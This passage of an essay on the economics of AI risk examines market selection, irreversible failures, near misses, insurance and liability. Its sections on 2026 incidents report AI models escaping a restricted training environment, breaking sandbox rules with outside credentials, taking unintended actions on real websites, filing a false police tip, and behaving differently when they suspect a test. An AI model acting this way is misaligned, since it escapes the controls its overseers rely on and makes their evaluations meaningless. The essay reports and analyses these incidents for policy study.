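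If a developer closed, its practices might survive, because a competitor could buy its models and hire its researchers, as Aurora did with Uber's self-driving unit. The closure would also change the race among the remaining developers. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among fewer firms makes them more careful. In Polborn's model, going from four firms to three makes them more reckless if winning is worth little compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but slightly more careful if winning is worth ten times as much.

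## What can selection do when a failure cannot be undone?

Market selection can correct an industry after a failure only if customers can still choose and there is a better firm for them to choose, because in the formula for market shares, a firm's results in one period change its share in the next. Failures differ a good deal in how far they leave these conditions intact. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them.

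### From a closed company to extinction

When an AI company closes for good, its shareholders may lose their whole investment, but almost everyone else can recover. Former employees, competitors and regulators can study what went wrong, and any surviving competitor can take over the customers. This kind of irreversibility helps selection, since closing a careless firm would achieve little if it could reopen a month later.

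If an AI system gives someone fatal medical advice, no later improvement can undo the death. The industry can still correct itself, because the developer, its rivals and the courts all remain, and a more careful competitor can grow. Selection then protects later customers, but only after earlier ones have been harmed.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. People can also copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards and pass the result on. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can learn from the mistake, and a competitor that keeps its weights private may win customers. Selection can therefore influence who builds the next model, but copies of the dangerous one stay in use even if its developer goes bankrupt. The danger may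 still fade, for example if people repair the software flaws that the model can exploit.

Institutions can suffer lasting damage without anyone dying. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools that adopt language models and may be unable to give them up, even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. Societies correct their mistakes partly through schools, courts, newspapers and elections, so damage to these makes further mistakes harder to correct. Market selection may also favor the companies that cause the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms.

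Market selection cannot correct a mistake that causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it and no competitor could grow. A developer that had spent heavily on safety would be no better off than one that had spent nothing. Selection could help only before then, by shrinking the careless developer after a lesser failure.

### More developers, more chances of ruin

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is

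1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 = 39.5%

because five developers over ten years have 50 chances to fail. If their failures always coincided, there would be only ten separate chances, and the figure would be 9.6%.

If each failure harms only the developer and its customers, selection works better when the five developers fail independently. At least one failure is then more likely than if they always failed together, but if one developer fails, the other four will almost certainly still be in business to take over its customers. If failures always coincide, all five fail at once and no better-run firm is left to grow.

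The comparison reverses if any one failure would ruin the world. The same 39.5% is then the chance of ruin, and making the developers more alike lowers it. With a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a common event decides all five outcomes in 60% of years, and a yearly risk of 1% each gives a 22.8% chance of ruin in ten years. Diversity among developers therefore helps selection when failures are local but raises the chance of ruin when a single failure is enough.

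Adding developers has the same effect:

| Independent developers | Chance of worldwide ruin in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% |
| 10 | 63.4% |

These figures assume that every developer has the same risk, that the risk stays at 1% a year, and that it does not depend on the number of developers. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the risk comes from the total amount of dangerous work, and five developers split the work that one would otherwise have done, each might have a risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of ruin in ten years would then be 9.5%, about the same as for a single developer. Competition could also make each developer more reckless, or trying a variety of methods could help them all find safer ones.

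Risks are unlikely to be equal either. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% risk of causing ruin per year and the fifth has a 4.6% risk. The total chance of ruin over ten years is 40%, much as before, but without the fifth developer it would be only 3.9%. Market selection could be very valuable if smaller failures drove the fifth developer out of business before it caused ruin.

Diverse safety methods also protect much better when one developer combines them than when each developer uses a different one. Two independent safeguards on the same model that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss only 1%, because an action has to get past both. But if any of five developers could ruin the world by failing, all five have to avoid failure.

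### When the most optimistic group decides

The number of independent developers matters for errors of judgement too. Suppose five groups each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a harmful release becomes more likely when more groups can each make it alone. In its model, all the groups want what is best for everyone, and they underestimate the value of a release as often as they overestimate it. But only one group has to go ahead, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. In one example, a single group would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four groups there is about an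 even chance that at least one does.

An irreversible decision makes the curse worse, because the cautious groups cannot repair the optimist's mistake. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but one landowner was enough. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home", and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Market selection offers little protection when a failure cannot be undone. Suppose five groups could each release a dangerous AI system, and four correctly hold back while the fifth releases it. The four gain nothing by holding back, and the fifth may attract customers before any harm appears. If the fifth also expects to profit from the release, it can be less optimistic about safety and still go ahead.

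The unilateralist's curse can also prevent caution. If five developers must all agree to pause AI development, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

Groups can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, voting or deferring to a common authority. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

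A group that cannot consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would mean if it alone favoured release. In a worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone group should act if it estimates that the value of acting is above zero, while each of four groups should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is a problem only for groups that ignore it. That is right in theory, but the required correction depends on how many groups there are and how independent their errors are, and an AI developer may know neither.

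Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the force of this objection, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. The historical record also includes only mistakes that humanity survived. It may support letting one developer try an unpopular training method, but it is poor evidence about actions that could end human history.

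### Why prices give little warning

Investors could punish a dangerous developer before a catastrophe by selling its shares as soon as they see the danger. They have a reason to do this if the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and leave its competitors standing, but not if it would cause human extinction.

Suppose investors value a government bond at $100 and a share in an AI developer at $200, and then come to believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction before either pays out. Nobody values a payment after extinction, so the bond falls to $90 and the share to $180, which is still twice the price of the bond. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives the general result that if two assets pay out at the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where payments are still worth something.

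Shares in a careful developer and a careless one should therefore fall by the same proportion, even if all the danger comes from the careless one. An investor who knows which company is likely to destroy the world would make no money by buying shares in the other instead. Even in a complete market, where people can buy a contract on any event, a contract that pays out after extinction is worthless.

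Prices may still carry some information about the total danger. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would have to rise to persuade them to save. A 1% yearly chance of extinction should add roughly one percentage point to the rate. But people who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save, so a high rate could reflect either expectation.

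Actual interest rates have moved the other way. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average fall corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which could be either extinction or unlimited plenty. The fall could equally mean that investors expected consumption to grow slightly more slowly.

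AI might also lower bond yields without investors expecting slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. It might enrich people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which advanced AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. So bond yields are hard to interpret, and even a clear signal would not identify the developer responsible.

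### A bet on the end of the world

Payment in advance is one way to bet on an event after which nobody could collect. Caplan (2017), an economist who finds the fear of AI doom fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because he was paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if he is right.

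The bet is a weaker test of beliefs about extinction than it appears. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner called it just a loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Extinction would cancel either debt, so the bank loan would be cheaper however likely he thinks extinction is.

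The same holds for Caplan as the lender. If he trusts Yudkowsky to repay, lending at 5.5% is better than lending at 2% however likely he thinks extinction is, because he cannot collect on either loan if the world ends. The terms therefore reveal very little about what either man believes. Yudkowsky also said the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view. He had proposed it partly as a joke, hoping to benefit from Caplan's habit of winning bets.

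*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and expects $500 plus inflation in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, so the bet amounts to a loan at more than 18% a year above inflation. Caplan adds that people who took their own predictions of doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who did. That is a fair challenge, though someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

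Advance payment also cannot move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs in the way Sandroni's theorem describes. A pessimist who is right has a little more to spend before extinction, and one who is wrong becomes poorer. So if a market still exists, the pessimists have lost their bets, even if the danger was as large as they thought. In the earlier example of accurate and complacent traders, a single accident gave the accurate group most of the wealth. If the accident were extinction, nobody would be left to collect, so sensible traders would not buy accident contracts, whatever they believed. If the accurate group kept buying them anyway, 20 years without an accident would reduce its share of wealth from 50% to 15%.

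### What survivors can infer from surviving

The historical record has a similar gap, since it can include wars, epidemics and industrial accidents but never an event that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we therefore systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen if we rely on how often we have observed them. This resembles the survivorship bias that comes from studying only firms that stayed in business, except that the missing disasters would also have killed the people who would have studied them.

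Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some histories are unobservable but denies that this biases our estimates. For example, suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the five independent developers pose no danger or that each has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. If the developers are dangerous, humanity has a 60.5% chance of surviving ten years. By Bayes's rule, survival raises the probability that they are safe from 50% to 62%. But someone might object that an observer was bound to find a decade without extinction in either case, so survival is no evidence and the figure should stay at 50%.

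A decade of survival is weak evidence on either view. The dispute also concerns only disasters that leave no observers. People would remain to record deaths from a misused model or a failed institution, so the absence of such deaths is ordinary evidence, though limited by the short record.

### The value of waiting

When a mistake cannot be undone, people have to learn before they make it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to wait for information before making an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. People who preserve the forest now can still clear it later, but they cannot reverse the clearing. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest today with preserving it forever. It leaves out a third option: waiting, learning more about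 what the forest contains, and then deciding. The value of waiting is how much more this option is worth than the better of the other two.

Suppose an AI product would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years, but has a 10% chance of also doing irreversible damage worth 150. On average, releasing it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, which is better than never releasing it. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether it is harmful, the developer could wait and release it only if it is safe. That gives a 90% chance of one year's benefits, which is worth 9. The value of waiting is 9 − 5 = 4.

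The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests detect every harmful product | 5 | 9 |
| Tests detect half of harmful products | 5 | 2 |
| Tests detect every harmful product, but the developer bears only a third of the damage | 15 to the developer | 9 to the developer |
| Harm appears in the first year, and withdrawing the product limits it to 20 | 17 | 9 |

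*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. In this example, the delay is worthwhile only if the tests detect at least 71% of harmful products. That could be difficult if models recognise tests and behave better during them.

A competitive market can remove much of a firm's reason to wait. The developer in the third row would release the product immediately because other people bear most of the damage. If a rival would capture the market during the year of testing, the developer might gain nothing by waiting, even if it had to pay for all the damage itself.

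Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Time without a disaster suggests that such uses are less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

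In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one does, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A disaster would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If output from the old technology grows by 2% a year and output from the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

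If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because misuse does more damage as the technology becomes more capable. Fast growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the few years of benefits lost to a delay.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors if the most damaging uses are among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough.

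The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings almost no benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people do not mind risk for its own sake, and they say early use might teach society to use the technology safely, a possibility their main model ignores.

### Learning by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a case where people discover a harm only by using AI, so they learn nothing by delaying adoption. The more they use it, the more likely they are to notice a harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, society learns about the dangers simply by letting time pass, as if scientists could discover them all in a laboratory.

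Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But suppose everyone uses it in the first period, learns by the second whether it is harmful, and can stop if it is. The 70% chance that they can go on using it safely is worth 0.63 if they value the second period at 90% of the first. This is more than the 0.2 they expect to lose in the first period, so full use at once is worthwhile.

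Irreversibility weakens this argument a good deal. If the chance of harm is 20%, immediate full use is best when people can give AI up later. If they cannot, it is better to start with only partial use, because the AI they have already adopted will keep doing damage after they learn that it is harmful. Gans finds that some early use can still be worthwhile because people learn from it.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how people can discover the danger. Many of AI's effects on schools, jobs and customers are hard to predict in a laboratory, which favours early use on a small scale. That approach makes no sense for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that avoiding even a small risk of extinction would be worth giving up a great deal of consumption.

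### Costs of delay, and failures that turn out to be recoverable

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be just as permanent. Similarly, patients can die while a useful medical AI is still in testing, and delay may miss an opportunity that does not return. If only the most careful developer waits, the others continue and most of the risk remains.

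AI might also prevent other catastrophes. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance each year of an unrecoverable disaster, and advanced AI would eliminate that risk. Waiting ten years to build it then adds about a 1% chance of such a disaster. Waiting is clearly worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 5% to 3%, but it makes the world less safe if it lowers that risk only to 4.5%. The choice depends on how much people would learn in those ten years, and they might not use the time well.

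The value of waiting may be small in practice. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that the value of waiting justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. For AI, better estimates of the chance and size of the harm might also change a decision more than the option to delay it.

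Many feared failures may be recoverable. Forests can partly grow back, and countries have rebuilt democratic institutions after dictatorships. If a school can stop using AI after a bad year, or engineers can quickly repair the flaws that a published model exploits, competitors and regulators have time to respond. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error applies in such cases, and treating every possible failure as final would sacrifice large benefits for little added safety.

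Developers can make some failures easier to reverse by releasing a product to a few customers first, keeping the old system running alongside it, or holding back the weights until others have had time to prepare. In the example of the two-year product, being able to withdraw it raised the value of an immediate release from 5 to 17, three times the gain from a year of perfect testing.

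## Can near misses, insurance or liability correct mistakes before a disaster?

If nobody can recover from the worst AI failures, developers have to learn from smaller events, or pay for their carelessness before a disaster happens. The break-ins of 2026 were near misses, events that could have caused great harm but caused little. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they train and test models. Insurers could also act early by charging risky firms higher premiums, and courts could do so by making those firms pay heavily for small accidents. Insurers and courts have done little of this for AI so far, and the largest possible losses are more than either could handle.

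### Why near misses often reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

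Near misses can justify worrying less about each incident even when they justify worrying much more overall. Suppose a developer expects a model to escape from a test once in ten years, and thinks the chance that an escape causes serious harm is equally likely to be 30% or 3%. It therefore expects serious harm about once in 61 years. Then five models escape in one year and none causes serious harm. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the 30% figure is right falls from 50% to 16%, and the average chance of serious harm per escape falls from 16.5% to 7.4%. But if the developer now expects five escapes a year, it should expect serious harm about once in three years.

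People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The second effect may be weak, since according to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, people who hear about an alarming near miss are only about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none.

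Airlines are probably the best case, since they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, according to the researcher Peter Madsen (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, The Daily Universe, 2016). *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that they improved after accidents, including other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning.

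Managers can help staff recognize near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used reports of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions and found that staff reported more near misses when the organization emphasized safety and when the project was more important. Laboratory experiments supported both results. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* adds that leaders have to stress safety relative to other goals, such as efficiency. Stressing safety in this way is harder for a company that is racing its competitors.

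The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of near miss that airlines learn from, because it was clearly a failure. Other AI failures looked much less alarming. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

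### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company announced the Hugging Face attack, describes an earlier problem with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

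OpenAI slowed its training in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Many training and testing jobs remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company also expanded a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and passes possible problems to automated investigators.

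This was not enough to prevent the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September, when the mechanism that should have stopped it failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It described full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

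According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system. This system addresses a weakness that the September escape exposed.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) called the impact minimal. So Anthropic did respond to near misses that looked harmless, though only after several alarming ones had shown everyone what to look for. In late November it delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes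 on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

All of this was learning, since no developer closed and customers barely reacted, and it was far faster than market selection, which would need decades to act on a rare danger. However, OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. With a fixed supply of chips, that would leave about 17% less computing power for everything else. A company that learns from a near miss has to keep up its precautions while rivals may not take them, and the memory of the near miss will fade.

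### Safer models or more suspicious ones?

In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the rules by using credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

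Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That was a different test, but it shows that a low rate of rule-breaking might mean little. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and broke no rules in those, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that it broke the rules in 78% of the rest.

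That is an extreme case and probably didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, although it voiced suspicion less often. This suggests that much of the improvement since Mythos 5 had another cause.

METR was more doubtful about what such evidence can show. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the misalignment of Anthropic's models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker. In May, METR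 (2026) had similarly judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research.

If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve, even if their behaviour in tests stays the same. A developer could respond well to every near miss it notices and still be unprepared for a model that hides its mistakes.

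### How insurance could act early

An insurer can turn a rare danger into a yearly cost. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. If an insurer covers the harm and charges each firm its expected loss, the careless firm pays $500 million a year and the careful one pays $50 million. This puts the careless firm at a disadvantage from the first year. Without insurance, a century might pass before an accident revealed the difference.

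This is the most promising market answer to slow selection, but the $450 million difference is only about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. Carelessness would still be profitable if it increased sales by a few percent.

It also requires an insurer that can tell the two firms apart. AI has no equivalent of the weather records that helped Florida's insurers price hurricane risk. An insurer that charges both firms the same makes carelessness cheaper, because the careless firm no longer bears its own losses. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can limit it by making the firm pay part of each claim, inspecting its practices, or refusing to cover a firm that skips agreed precautions.

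### Why shared losses defeat pooling

Insurance normally works by pooling many separate risks. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million because of an AI failure. On average it pays 100 claims a year, or $1 billion. If the failures are independent, $1.3 billion would cover the claims in almost any year.

Now suppose that all the customers use the same base model, and a fault in it strikes them all or none of them. The average is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $100 billion in the rest. Even a slight correlation does a lot of damage:

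| Correlation between customers' losses | Standard deviation of yearly claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 billion |
| 0.01 | $1.0 billion |
| 0.1 | $3.1 billion |
| 1 | $9.9 billion |

When losses are correlated, adding customers soon stops reducing an insurer's risk per customer, for the same reason that a hundred similar AI developers count as only a few independent ones.

An insurer could hold enough money to pay all claims in the worst year, but that is expensive. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $100 billion at risk, premiums must cover that $5 billion as well as the $1 billion in average annual claims. Customers would then pay six times their expected losses, and many would go uninsured. An insurer that holds less money can lower its premiums, but it goes bankrupt when the fault appears, as at least 11 insurers did after Hurricane Andrew.

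Insurers seem well aware of this. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Nobody yet knew how many insurers would add the clauses to their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, and there was no clear standard on what they covered.

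John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposed broad exclusions for AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes him as saying that there had been few claims so far and that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up. Doyle has an interest in selling cover, but he is right that an exclusion gives up the benefit of pricing the risk. A business that loses its cover for AI has a reason to use less AI, but no new reason to choose the safer of two models.

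Frontier developers face the same problem on a larger scale. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But insurance had already failed to cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

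Some experts consider much larger losses quite likely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, if companies and governments add no new precautions. These estimates are personal judgements with no track record behind them. Insurers could probably absorb a loss of about $100 billion, since the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated that natural catastrophes cost them $137 billion in 2024, but they could not absorb a loss of $10 trillion.

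### When insurers can act as regulators

Insurers sometimes write safety codes, inspect customers and pay for safety research, but at other times they cut prices to win business and ask few questions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain the difference. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. This is most likely when the insured firms had poor incentives to begin with.

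Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, since the market already gives the firm some reason to protect its customers. Trout points to both the race for market share and the optimism of many AI founders, who may underestimate rare dangers.

Trout does not expect the insurance market to solve this by itself, and proposes a law requiring the few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers could not comply by using a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. With no competitors, the specialised insurer would have no reason to underprice risk to win customers, as Florida's insurers did before Hurricane Andrew. If the insurer were a mutual, developers would share the cost of one another's carelessness,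 so each would want the others inspected.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal also cannot make the largest losses insurable. Its main benefit would be an inspector with its own money at stake, even if that money covered only a small part of the possible harm.

### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Liability is meant to give a firm the same reason to avoid other people's losses as its own. It fails when the losses are greater than the firm's wealth, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the world $50 billion a year on average. But the developer can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so the precaution would save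 it just $5 billion a year. If the precaution costs $20 billion a year, the developer will skip it, even though the world would gain more than the precaution costs.

Shavell showed that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays nothing if it took reasonable care. In the example, taking the precaution would save the developer $10 billion a year in expected payments, so it would pay up to $10 billion for it instead of $5 billion. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what reasonable care is, and nobody knows that for frontier AI.

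In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues that when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a disaster no insurer could cover, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Suppose the same developer has a 10% yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster. It could never pay $9 trillion of the larger harm, which is an expected $9 billion a year. Adding $90 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the developer face that expected cost, and it could afford to pay.

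This would turn near misses into the early losses that market selection depends on, but it would overturn much of American law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 900 times the harm. The award would also depend on a jury's estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

Even a well-calculated award helps only if the same precautions prevent both the small accident and the large one. Weil therefore proposes making the award depend on how much precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A company facing $90 billion in damages also has a strong reason to hide its near misses. American aviation regulators instead protect pilots from some penalties if they report their own unintentional mistakes.

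American states began testing liability for AI in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states' attorneys general followed in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. These cases concern harm to a product's own users, and Trout thinks market forces already help with that kind of harm.

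California's case comes closer to Weil's idea. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins a large award, other developers will have a financial reason to prevent near misses as well as disasters.

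### How nuclear operators police each other

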